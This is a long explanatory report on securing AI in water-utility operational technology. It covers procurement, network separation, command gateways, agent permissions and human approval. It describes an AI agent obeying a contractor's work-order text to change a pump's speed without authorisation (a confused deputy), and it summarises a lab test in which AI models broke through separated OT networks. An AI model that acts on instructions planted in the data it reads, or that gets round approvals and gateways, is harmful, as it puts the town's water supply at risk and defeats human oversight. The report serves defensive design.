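This is a helpful template because it makes the buyer write down the purpose, the limits and what would count as success before seeing a sales demonstration. But the only risk it names is that staff might replace equipment too early. It does not mention that the model might miss a failure when staff who trusted it have skipped an inspection. It also omits any comparison with simpler technology, although the agencies ask for one on the previous page.

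A buyer should also put a number on "rare" false alarms. Suppose the water utility has 20 pumps and each fails about once in five years, so it expects four failures a year. A model checks every pump once a day, or 7,300 checks a year. If 1% of those checks raise a false alarm, staff will get about 73 false alarms and at most four useful warnings. The supplier could truthfully advertise a 1% false-alarm rate even though about 95% of the product's alarms are false. Elsewhere in their guidance, the agencies tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, and a buyer should add that comparison to the template.

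### The same assessment for the water utility

The generator model only makes recommendations. The table covers the utility's model at the first and third grades of autonomy. It uses the agencies' headings and adds two more, for the simpler alternative and the grounds for refusal. All figures are invented for illustration.

| | First grade: the AI advises | Third grade: the AI acts alone within fixed limits |
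|---|---|---|
| Use | Suggests a chlorine setpoint and pump speeds every hour; the control-room operator enters them | Sends new setpoints to the PLCs every five minutes |
| Problem | Staff react late when the river changes, and pumps use too much electricity | The same, and staff have no time for frequent small adjustments |
| Goal | Give two hours' warning that the dose needs to change | Keep chlorine within 0.1 milligrams per litre of its target 95% of the time |
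| Simpler alternative | A better reference table | A PLC that adjusts the dose to the flow and the sensor reading |
| Main risk | The operator enters a bad suggestion or ignores a good one | Badly dosed water leaves the plant before anyone notices |
| Stakeholders | Control-room operators, process engineer, CIO and CISO | The same people, the PLC supplier, and the executive who answers for water quality |
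| Safety and security requirements | The model cannot send commands; each suggestion shows the readings behind it; at most two false alarms a week | Limits on the dose and its rate of change that the model cannot alter; automatic return to ordinary control; a record of every change |
| Success measures | Chlorine use and pumping energy each down 3% | Each down 5%, with no breach of the chlorine or pressure limits |
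| Grounds for refusal | Staff do no better with the model than with the table | The supplier cannot explain what happens when a sensor drifts, or staff cannot run the plant without the model |

A 5% saving is a moderate target compared with the cuts that K-water and RL Core report. But a utility can always save chlorine by using too little, so the saving should count only while the water stays within its limits. The generator example has a milder form of this problem, since the easiest way to cut maintenance costs is to do less maintenance.

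The first and third grades need very different amounts of evidence. At the first, a control-room operator sees each suggestion and may enter a few new values during a shift, while at the third, the model can make 288 changes a day. A supplier may use identical software for both and present the move from one to the other as a change of settings. But a record of good suggestions gives the utility only part of the evidence it needs, because staff may have quietly rejected the worst suggestions.

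The utility should also decide separately whether the model may control the chlorine and whether it may control the pumps. Federal limits cover chlorine but not pump speeds, so the engineers would have to set their own limits for the pumps. Those limits matter because a sudden change of speed can burst a pipe, and low pressure can draw dirty groundwater in through leaks. The utility might reasonably let the model control the pumps and only advise on chlorine, or the reverse.

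Based on the evidence in the table, the utility could accept the first grade but refuse the third until it has compared the model with ordinary control through at least one storm season. That would fit the advice of CISA and ASD's ACSC to limit AI's active control of OT when no human is in the loop. The case for refusal would be stronger if the product used a language model to choose the dose, because the agencies say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

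The assessment is much harder to complete for an agent that plans and acts alone. NIST asks organisations to define the specific tasks an AI system will support and the scope of its application. But if the utility gives an agent a goal such as "Keep the town supplied this weekend", the agent chooses the tasks after the assessment is over. The utility could assess every command the agent can send, but it would also have to consider commands that are safe individually but harmful in combination.

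### What to demand from the supplier

Much of the information in the assessment has to come from the supplier. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to use the contract to obtain it, along with some control over the product. Their terms build on CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a guide to buying OT products that the agency wrote with 11 partners. CISA and its partners argue that attackers tend to target particular OT products rather than organisations, because one weakness in a product exposes many victims. This is a good reason to choose products carefully. The guidance offers much less evidence about whether suppliers accept the AI terms or whether the terms prevent accidents.

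The supplier should explicitly describe the AI features embedded in its product and say where the models come from and where they run. The agencies note that a lack of transparency could hide functions that make outside connections or change normal engineering work. The utility should also ask for a list of every command the product can send, including those that are switched off at delivery.

A **software bill of materials (SBOM)** lists the components in a piece of software. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, the utility can search its SBOMs to see which of its systems, if any, contain it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) says that each new version or update should come with its own SBOM, and that a missing entry should be marked as either unknown or deliberately withheld. A buyer can press a supplier for withheld information,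 but should worry if the supplier does not know what is in its own product.

An ordinary SBOM may not describe an AI model well. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of additional entries for AI. They include the model's producer and version, its known weaknesses, its intended application, how data flows between components and to outside services, and whether the supplier uses customers' data to improve the model. For the dosing model, the intended-application entry could show that the supplier designed it for swimming pools.

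An SBOM is useful only if it reaches someone who can use it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include one in a product's technical documentation. CISA recommends automated tools for checking SBOMs because modern organisations have too much software to check by hand. A small utility without such tools would probably file the SBOM and not use it. CISA also acknowledges that cloud software may change so often that the stream of new SBOMs could overwhelm both suppliers and customers.

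**Limits on the use of plant data.** CISA and ASD’s ACSC say two kinds of data need protection. Engineering data, such as network diagrams and control logic, stays valuable to an attacker for years. Measurements such as pressure and flow normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may preserve their patterns for much longer. CISA explains that attackers often need this kind of knowledge to get past safety checks and do lasting damage.

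The agencies want a data policy that covers where the supplier stores the data, how it travels and how it is encrypted. They also warn that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's orders. They recognise that operators may not want suppliers to train AI on operational data, but a total ban would not work here, because a dosing model has to learn how this river and this plant behave. The contract could allow the supplier to use the data to train the utility's own model, but not for other customers' products. This restriction needs to be in the contract from the start, since removing data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file.

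Some OT devices with built-in AI need the internet to work, so CISA and ASD's ACSC tell buyers to ask whether a product can run on site or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. Even a language model can run this way, as GE Vernova's power-plant assistant does. If the connection fails at the first grade, staff go back to their reference table, but at the third grade another controller must take over at once. A cloud-only product is therefore a much worse choice there.

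**Notice of unsafe outputs.** Software suppliers commonly announce security flaws, and CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI suppliers to also tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If the dosing model recommends too little chlorine during an algae bloom at another town's plant, the utility should hear about it before its own river has a bloom. The agencies suggest no deadline, so the contract should set one. A few days might be acceptable for a tool that only gives advice, but the supplier should notify customers within hours if the model changes the dose every five minutes.

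**The right to disable AI features.** The contract should state when AI features can be enabled or disabled, and the operator should control that setting. The rest of the product should work with them disabled. Otherwise, a utility that doesn't want the AI in a pump controller would have to give up the controller too. CISA demands more broadly that operators have "full autonomy" over the product, including its maintenance and changes. Buyers should also look for products that let them decide when to install patches, and ask whether adding their own security software would affect the warranty.

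A national grid company can probably negotiate all six terms, but a town's water utility may have to accept the supplier's standard contract or walk away. The profile that Sheh and Stanley describe is supposed to help operators communicate their requirements in a form that developers and suppliers can act on. If many utilities made the same demands, suppliers would have more reason to agree. Until then, a small buyer might do best to insist on control over updates and over whether AI features are turned on, because those two terms protect it even when the supplier discloses little.

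### When an update lets an advisory tool act

Suppose the utility has approved the dosing model at the first grade. Eighteen months later the supplier releases a new version with a feature called "auto-apply", which sends each suggestion straight to the PLC. A technician installs the update with that month's other patches. Someone on the night shift finds the feature and turns it on to save typing.

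The approval on file no longer describes the system. The utility had judged that the main risk was an operator entering a bad suggestion, but operators no longer enter the suggestions. The model can now send commands, which the utility's requirements ruled out, and nobody decided to change that requirement. The success measures might even improve for a while.

This failure is plausible, although no published account seems to describe it happening in a real plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect suppliers to offer increasingly sophisticated devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control". The utility risks moving from advice to automatic control by accident, whereas ENEOS made that change at its chemical plant deliberately, after checking recommendations for six months.

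Most parts of a remedy are scattered through the guidance. NIST tells organisations to keep mapping their systems as capabilities, context and risks change. CISA wants products that track changes to their settings and control logic, and a new SBOM should accompany the update. But an SBOM lists components, so it would not show that a supplier had enabled automatic control by changing a setting. Neither NIST's core functions nor the joint principles list a change in autonomy as an automatic reason to repeat the assessment.

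The utility can close this gap itself by writing narrower approvals. Instead of approving "the dosing model", it could approve version 3.2 to display suggested chlorine setpoints and pump speeds, with no ability to send commands. Any change to the commands it can send would end the approval, and a new version would need testing and at least a short review before installation. The network should also block commands from any system approved only to advise, so that a mistaken setting does not change the chlorine dose.

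An approval can also lapse without a software update. For example, an engineer might write a short script that copies the model's suggestions into the SCADA system. This would move the utility from the first grade to the third, even though the supplier had changed nothing and its SBOM was still accurate. The inventory would reflect this change only if someone regularly checked what each system actually does.

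### Is an adviser already part of the control system?

Gogia told Network World that AI which influences a physical process, even indirectly, is part of the control system. He would therefore say that the utility originally drew its line in the wrong place, because the dosing model needed safety engineering from the day it began making recommendations.

His strongest point is that small changes in software can alter what a plant does without sending any command. His examples are a smoothing algorithm that filters out weak signals and a change in how sensor data is scaled. If the utility's model, which is only supposed to give advice, smooths the chlorine readings too heavily, the control-room operator may see a steady line while the real level falls. The operator then leaves the dose alone, and the town gets under-treated water.

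CISA and ASD's ACSC partly agree. They define an AI-enabled OT system as any OT system or network with at least one AI component, which would include the advisory model if it ran on the plant network. But they treat "passive" and "active" AI differently. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies advise caution with active systems, which directly influence control, because problems can escalate before staff notice.

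The Homeland Security risk types cannot resolve the disagreement because they classify failures by cause, so an over-smoothed chlorine reading and a wrong automatic dose would fall in the same category. NIST's functions help more because they tie the answer to the system's use and possible harm, but they do not define where the control system begins.

Taken literally, Gogia's rule covers too much. A long-range weather forecast and a language model that drafts work orders both influence a water plant indirectly. If the utility reviewed each of them as thoroughly as a chlorine controller, its few engineers would use up their time on systems that can do little harm. The agencies' distinction could cover too little. Under it, a tool that only displays numbers could get only a light review, even when staff have no other numbers to go by.

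A better way to classify AI uses is by what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody questioned it. A bad work order would probably delay a repair, and a mechanic would have a chance to notice the mistake. A bad chlorine suggestion could affect the town's tap water within hours if the operator had come to trust the model. The utility should therefore ask Gogia's worst-case questions about the dosing model while it only suggests doses, and set dose limits that apply whether an operator or the model enters the dose. It can leave the work-order assistant to the IT department, as long as the assistant has no connection to the pumps.

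## Separating networks and limiting what AI can reach

An AI work-order assistant cannot change a pump's speed if no network path leads from it to the pump. Operators have built plant networks on this principle for decades, mainly to keep intruders out, and it restrains a faulty AI just as well. The principle suits AI that only reads plant data, but an AI that sends commands needs the kind of path into the plant that network designers tried to remove.

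### Zones, conduits and the buffer network

Under IEC 62443, the industrial security standard, operators divide their equipment into zones, which are groups of devices with the same security requirements. The communication channels that link one zone to another are grouped into conduits. The operator assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target security level, from 1 for protection against accidents and casual misuse to 4 for protection against the most capable attackers. These levels are unrelated to those of the Purdue model.

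The water utility could put its office computers in one zone, the SCADA servers and control-room screens in another, and the PLCs, pumps and sensors in a third. The switch that cuts power to the dosing pump would get its own zone, because the standard calls for separating safety equipment from ordinary controls. The utility would then list every conduit between the zones and block all other traffic between them.

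A dosing model needs a place in this scheme, with a conduit for everything it reads or controls. Anyone can later check whether the "advisory" model can send commands by looking up its conduits. But a conduit controls only which devices communicate and how, so it would let through a bad chlorine setpoint as readily as a good one.

Operators usually separate the office network from the plant network with a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a small buffer network with a firewall on each side. No connection runs straight through it. The plant copies its measurements to a server in the DMZ, and office staff read the copy. A technician working remotely logs in to a jump host, a specially secured computer in the DMZ, and connects from there to the plant's equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC want any new connection for AI to go through the operator's existing DMZ or jump host and follow the operator's usual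 approval rules, so a supplier could not, for example, attach its own modem to the dosing controller.

### Sending data out with no way back

A firewall can enforce one-way traffic, but someone can change its settings by mistake. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware, typically with an optical link that has a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing on the receiving side can send a signal back. Because the receiver cannot confirm a message or request a missing one, the sender has to repeat data or add error correction.

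For AI, CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer "push-based or brokered architectures". In a push-based design, the plant controls what is sent and starts each transfer. If the AI instead logged in to the plant's database whenever it needed data, the plant would have to keep an inbound connection open and a password active at all times. In a brokered design, a server takes data from the plant and passes it to the AI, so the two never connect directly. The agencies recommend sending only the values or summaries that the model needs. For data going to the business network, they want one-way transfer and a holding area that staff can audit.

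Their reason is that the AI system should not become a lasting route for attackers into OT. An AI server is a tempting way in because many people can reach it, including the supplier that updates it, the cloud company that may host it, and the office staff who look at its results. In a push-based design, an intruder who took over the server would get the plant's data but no connection for sending commands. The same barrier stops a malfunctioning model from sending commands.

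The one-way link does not protect data after it leaves the plant, and a control-room operator can still enter a bad suggestion by hand. The link can also make it harder to display the AI's results. In an example about predictive maintenance, the agencies say that dashboards tracking the AI should ideally appear in the existing control-room displays. If the model runs outside the plant, its results can reach those displays only by an inbound path, which the one-way link does not allow. A separate screen on the same desk would keep the link one-way but give the operator one more thing to watch.

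### Zero trust in a plant

A strong boundary doesn't help much against an intruder who is already inside. Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an intruder is already there. It doesn't trust users or devices just because they are on the internal network, and it bases each access decision on identity, context and risk.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which the agency wrote with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, explains how to use this approach in a plant. The agencies warn against simply copying it from IT. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so an old PLC cannot check who sent a command. The operator has to put checks around the PLC instead, such as requiring a second proof of identity at the jump host.

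CISA and its partners call network separation one of the most effective controls in OT, but they note that it fails when people bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks or write firewall rules that allow too much. The agencies therefore want operators to enforce separation as a policy, keep checking it, and divide the network more finely where they can. At the finest level, an operator sets read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC.

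This is probably the guide's most useful measure for AI, although the guide does not discuss AI. The utility could let its model read every value on the dosing PLC but write none of them. If it later allowed the model to act, it would add write permission for the chlorine setpoint alone. Moving from the first grade of autonomy to the third would then require an engineer to make a specific change that a colleague could see. Many older PLCs do not support such permissions, so a separate device has to enforce them.

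The guide also tells operators not to connect their IT and OT identity systems, because attackers have used shared accounts to cross from one to the other. An agent that drafts work orders in the office and schedules pumps in the plant would need two identities, and using two agents would be simpler. Each zone should also be able to keep running when its outside connections fail, which a plant cannot do if it needs a cloud-hosted model to dose chlorine.

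Some of the advice fits people better than AI. CISA recommends "just-in-time" access, which gives someone elevated rights only when needed and for a limited period. Operators often use it to limit a supplier's remote connection to a maintenance window. A technician can log off after the job, but a model that adjusts the chlorine every five minutes needs ongoing access.

### A separate identity for each agent

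The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners has more detailed rules for software that stays connected, although the agencies wrote them for IT systems.

Each agent gets its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents, periodically compares it with the agents running, and denies access to any unregistered ones. If the utility's pump scheduler and report writer shared an account, staff could not block one without blocking the other, and they would struggle to tell which had changed a pump speed.

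The agencies then apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and an agent that needs extra rights for one step should lose them as soon as that step is done. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

The organisation should also check permission at every request, using a central service that holds the current rules. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial approval. If an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent can still use account functions that should have needed fresh approval each time.

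An ordinary day at the water utility shows the same weakness. The pump scheduler starts at six in the morning with permission to run all the pumps. At ten, a mechanic opens up Pump 3 for repair and an engineer withdraws the scheduler's right to use it. If the software checked permission only at six, the scheduler can still try to start the pump at eleven. (The mechanic should have isolated the pump's power as well, and should never rely on a software permission.)

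The central service that checks every action can fail, and plants give priority to staying in operation, so CISA calls emergency access for staff non-negotiable and suggests closely audited "break-glass" accounts that bypass the normal controls. An AI does not need such an account, because if the service fails, the utility's model loses write access, the PLC holds the last setpoint, and the control-room operator takes over. The delay that checks add is not a serious problem either when the model acts every five minutes. Utilities may therefore find it easier to impose strict checks on the AI than on their own staff, as long as the plant can run without the AI.

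### The confused deputy

Someone can get an agent to misuse its legitimate permissions even if every agent has its own identity and those permissions are up to date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a purchasing agent.

An organisation lets an AI agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. Over time, other agents start to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can get contracts changed and payments approved. No alert goes off, because the records show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

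Security specialists call the agent in this story a **confused deputy**, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker had no authority to approve payments, but got the agent to use its own authority instead.

Least privilege would have limited the loss, since an agent that can only draft contracts cannot pay anyone. Short-lived credentials would have given the attacker less time. Checking permission at each action might not have helped, because if the central service checks only whether the purchasing agent may approve payments, the request will pass every time. The service also has to establish who originated the request and whether that person has the right to make it. The agencies recommend verifying the caller's identity, but this gets difficult when a request has passed through several agents.

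At the water utility, a confused deputy could do damage even without an attacker. An agent might schedule the pumps and also read work orders. Suppose a contractor who may file work orders but not operate pumps writes that Pump 3 should run at full speed for a vibration test. The agent could treat this as an instruction and speed up the pump in the middle of the night, when demand is low and pipe pressure is already high. The contractor would have changed the pump's speed without permission, and only the agent would appear in the record.

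The agencies suggest dividing such work between roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". The utility's reader would go through the work orders but have no access to the pumps. Its actuator would never receive the contractor's text, only a short form with a pump number, a speed, a time and the name of an authorised person. This arrangement is clumsier than one capable agent, but it prevents the contractor from using the AI to do things they aren't authorised to do.

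A predictive model like K-water's is harder to confuse in this way because it doesn't take requests, but anyone who can alter the sensor readings it uses can still influence the dose.

### From reading data to setting pump speeds

At the first grade of autonomy, the utility can follow the agencies' preferred design closely. The chlorine sensor sends its reading to the PLC, and the SCADA server collects it along with flow, temperature and pump speeds. The server sends these values through a data diode to a computer in the DMZ, and the supplier's cloud-hosted model retrieves them from there. The model's suggestion appears on a separate screen in the control room. The operator reads it and types a new setpoint into the SCADA system, so the model's output can reach the plant only through a person.

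At the third grade, the model sends a new setpoint to the PLC every five minutes, and nobody enters it by hand. A data diode that only carries data out of the plant blocks these messages, so the utility must keep an inbound path open, which the first design was meant to avoid.

CISA and ASD's ACSC describe no equivalent architecture for AI that writes to the plant. They advise general caution about active control and ask operators to make sure the process can return to traditional automation or manual operation. A utility that has decided to open an inbound path also needs guidance on how to design it.

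One option is to move the model into the plant network. The commands then never cross the outer boundary, and the plant does not depend on the internet. But software updates still have to come in, and so do weather forecasts if the model uses them. For security software in OT, CISA suggests a staging server in the DMZ that downloads updates and passes them on, and a utility could use one for its model. The plant network would then receive occasional updates, which staff can examine first, instead of a constant stream of commands. The drawback is that a compromised model would already be close to the PLCs.

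| | Model reads only, outside the plant | Model writes, outside the plant | Model writes, inside the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant data | Pushed out through a diode | Pushed out through a diode | Stays in the plant |
| Route for new setpoints | A control-room operator types them | A permanent inbound path | An internal conduit to the PLC |
| What else must enter the plant | Nothing | Nothing, if the supplier maintains the model outside | Updates, forecasts, supplier support |
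| If an intruder controls the model | Data theft, false suggestions | Data theft, false commands | False commands and a position near the PLCs |
| If the internet fails | Staff use their reference table | The PLC holds the last setpoint; staff take over | The model continues, perhaps without forecasts |

For a narrow dosing model that rarely changes, the third column is probably the better way to allow writing. It is less suitable for a large language model because the utility would need expensive computers on site.

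Another option is to have the plant start the connection. The model leaves each new setpoint on a server in the DMZ, and a program inside the plant collects it. The firewall can then block every connection that begins outside, which arguably satisfies the agencies' wish to avoid persistent inbound access. An intruder who controlled the model could not log in to the plant but could still choose the chlorine dose, so the utility also has to restrict what the message may contain.

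### A gateway that accepts only listed commands

A command gateway is a small computer or program between the AI and the PLC. It compares each message with fixed rules and passes on only those that comply. The researchers who let a language-model agent change settings on air-drying equipment used this kind of software.

For the water utility, an engineer might write the following rules, with figures invented for illustration:

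- The gateway accepts only two commands, one for the chlorine setpoint and one for the speed of a named pump.
- The chlorine setpoint must be between 0.6 and 1.2 milligrams per litre, and may change by at most 0.05 every five minutes.
- Pump speed must be between 50% and 90% of maximum, and may change by at most 2 percentage points a minute.
- Each message must carry the model's cryptographic signature and be less than a minute old.
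- If a message breaks a rule, the gateway discards it, keeps the last accepted value and alerts the control room.

Neither the model nor its supplier can edit these rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend constraints that agents cannot override. They mention deny lists, which name what an agent may not do, and allow lists, which name the tools it may use. An allow list is much safer in a plant because nobody can think of every harmful command in advance. The agencies warn that an outdated allow list can let an agent reach more than anyone intended, so the list also needs upkeep.

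The gateway limits how far and how fast a failing model can move the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is 0.9 and the model begins to fail, sending only requests for more chlorine. The gateway lets the setpoint rise in six steps over 30 minutes and stops it at 1.2, well below the yearly average that US law allows. Staff have half an hour to notice the failure before the setpoint reaches 1.2.

It protects much less against harmful commands that the rules allow. A faulty model could hold the chlorine at 0.6 through a week when the river water needed more. It could also slow every pump to 50% at once, which might leave the hilltop streets without pressure even though each command was within range.

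An engineer could add rules for total flow, for nights, and for when a reservoir is out of service, but each rule makes the gateway more like a second control system, with its own faults.

That problem limits how much a gateway can help with an agent at the fourth grade, which plans and acts alone. The agent's allow list would have to include pumps, valves and filter washing for it to do its job. Twenty pumps that are either on or off already allow more than a million combinations, before counting speeds, valves or the order of events. A utility can review the whole list for a model with one or two outputs in an afternoon and know the worst it permits, but a review of the agent's list would reveal only the worst that a single command could do.

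### Separation against AI-driven attacks

Attackers can use AI too, and the best public evidence on how well separated networks withstand AI-driven attacks comes from a test by Booz Allen, a US technology and consulting firm, described in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026). The firm built an isolated network in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, to represent a manufacturing plant. The network had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform and a robotic arm, arranged in layers like those in a working factory. The firm told the AI models where the networks began and ended but gave them no engineering documents. The models had to pause for human approval before any physical action.

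Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met their objectives in all eight scenarios. In a single run, they got from the perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes, which shows that such speed is possible but not that it is typical. Even so, a utility that relies on a person to spot an intruder and disconnect the plant may not have enough time.

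According to Pogorelec, firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. Settings on individual devices also had some effect, and one prevented a remote motor start during one run. The models mostly did things a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster.

In the test, a single SCADA gateway in the laboratory had standing connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. A gateway that can reach the whole plant is a valuable target, so the utility's command gateway should be able to write only to the dosing PLC and the pumps on its list.

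Booz Allen chose the objectives, built the network and has a commercial interest in the result. Its marketing page *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* promotes managed security services and the same Chantilly laboratory. The company also sells zero trust designs for OT, and in a company release it tied earlier research on AI attackers to a defence product called Vellox Labs Guile. A company that sells protection has little reason to build a test network that is unusually hard to break into, though this does not make the results false.

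Evidence from real intrusions supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. In May 2026 the industrial security company Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector system as a possible route to operational technology (OT), though Pogorelec notes there was no evidence that the attacker reached any control systems.

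CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The victims include federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The alert is not specific to OT, and it doesn't give the number of incidents or indicate how many reached a plant.

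CISA found that the agents had increased the speed of intrusions and the number of organisations and routes attackers could try, but had not changed attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they look for. The agency therefore recommends familiar measures, including least privilege, network separation and exposing fewer systems to the internet. These are sensible, but operators have not necessarily adopted them. A small utility might once have escaped attention because breaking in took a specialist several days. It can rely less on that now, and every inbound path it opens for its own AI gives an automated intruder another route to try.

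The alert also recommends looking for unusual outgoing traffic. This matters for utilities with a push-based design because plant data leaves their networks all day by a route that staff expect to be busy.

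## Human approval of AI actions

A command gateway blocks a chlorine setpoint outside its limits but lets through a wrong setpoint within them. The guidance relies mainly on human approval to catch the mistakes that get through. Operators can find plenty of advice on when to ask for approval, but very little on whether the approver will notice a mistake.

### What the agencies and the EU ask for

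CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because the AI may respond too slowly. If an AI does update control logic by itself, they suggest building in pauses where a person can intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state can trigger a pause. For example, the water utility's model might set pump speeds by itself but wait for approval whenever a reservoir falls below half full or two chlorine sensors disagree. The agencies expect people to contribute context and catch errors, and say that taking part keeps staff trained for emergencies.

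The May 2026 guidance on agents is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to block agents from taking any high-impact action until a human has approved it. Their examples, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, come from IT. Designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, and must not leave that decision to the agent. This matters because an agent that underestimates a danger would also underestimate the need to ask. The agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

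Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight but does not generally require anyone to approve each action. It covers only high-risk systems, which may or may not include the dosing model. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. A model that resets the chlorine dose every five minutes could probably comply if a competent operator watched it and could intervene.

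Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the utility decides how many other screens the operator has to watch at night. Regulators will also struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has yet set clear standards for when oversight is "effective".

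### One approval, step by step

Suppose the utility's model works at the second grade of autonomy, where it acts only after approval. After heavy rain muddies the river, the model proposes raising the chlorine setpoint from 0.9 to 1.1 milligrams per litre. The proposal should include the exact command, the reason for it and an expiry time, such as ten minutes.

The operator then needs evidence, and approval screens often provide too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents that handle files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt was part of the problem. These prompts typically showed a command but not its effect. The equivalent in a plant would be a prompt to approve writing a number to a PLC's memory. A more useful screen would show the operator the river readings, the model's predicted chlorine level at the tap, and how long a mistake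 would take to correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly recommends making consequences and reversibility clearer.

The next step is an independent check, which must use information that the model did not produce. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors, including their own senses. At the utility, a technician could test a water sample by hand. Software can also do some of the checking. Argonne National Laboratory describes GridMind, a research assistant for power grids whose numbers come from tested engineering tools and are verified before the user sees them. This should catch an invented number, but it would not catch bad data from a faulty sensor that feeds both the AI and the tools.

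Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own judgement gradually review differently and find the change hard to notice. The utility could show the operator the raw readings and ask for a dose before revealing the model's suggestion. That would be practical for a few decisions a day but not for hundreds.

The operator should be able to approve, reject or alter the proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product with one mode for simply confirming an action and another for changing its details. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the proposal expires and the PLC holds the old setpoint. Holding the old setpoint is a reasonable default on a dry day, but in a storm it could leave the water under-treated.

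The gateway should accept only the exact command the operator approved, accept it only once, and reject it if the readings have changed much since approval. Otherwise, the model could get one dose approved and then send another. The gateway should also record who approved the command and what the screen showed.

### Whether people notice the machine's errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation." Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. But people cannot watch a screen closely for long when little happens on it, and operators who rarely run the process themselves lose the skills they need to take over. Bainbridge also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer was installed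 because it could weigh more information, and do so faster, than a person.

Research on automation bias distinguishes between following bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues that found the first kind of error. Participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Stein describes the second kind as treating the system's silence as evidence. An approval step does not prevent this second kind, because nobody asks the operator about a dose increase that the model failed to propose.

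Expertise seems to help, but it is unclear how much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four studies all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. But in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, experienced tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for online workers. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on those questions.

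The recent experiment closest to a real control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. The first group had ordinary displays. The second also had a system that filtered out minor alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of these plus an AI that detected faults early and recommended recovery steps.

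In two fairly simple pressure faults, the group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster than the group with only the filter and on-screen procedures. In a harder test, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not clearly do better on anything else, so the advice helped least in the most demanding case. The experiment did not include wrong advice, so it cannot show whether participants would have caught it.

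Two studies from August 2026 did include bad proposals, although neither involved industrial equipment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of those seven and spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, so approving them was not always careless.

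The other study tested Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

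Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a control-room operator responsible for a town's water supply would probably be more careful. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because professionals get tired too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

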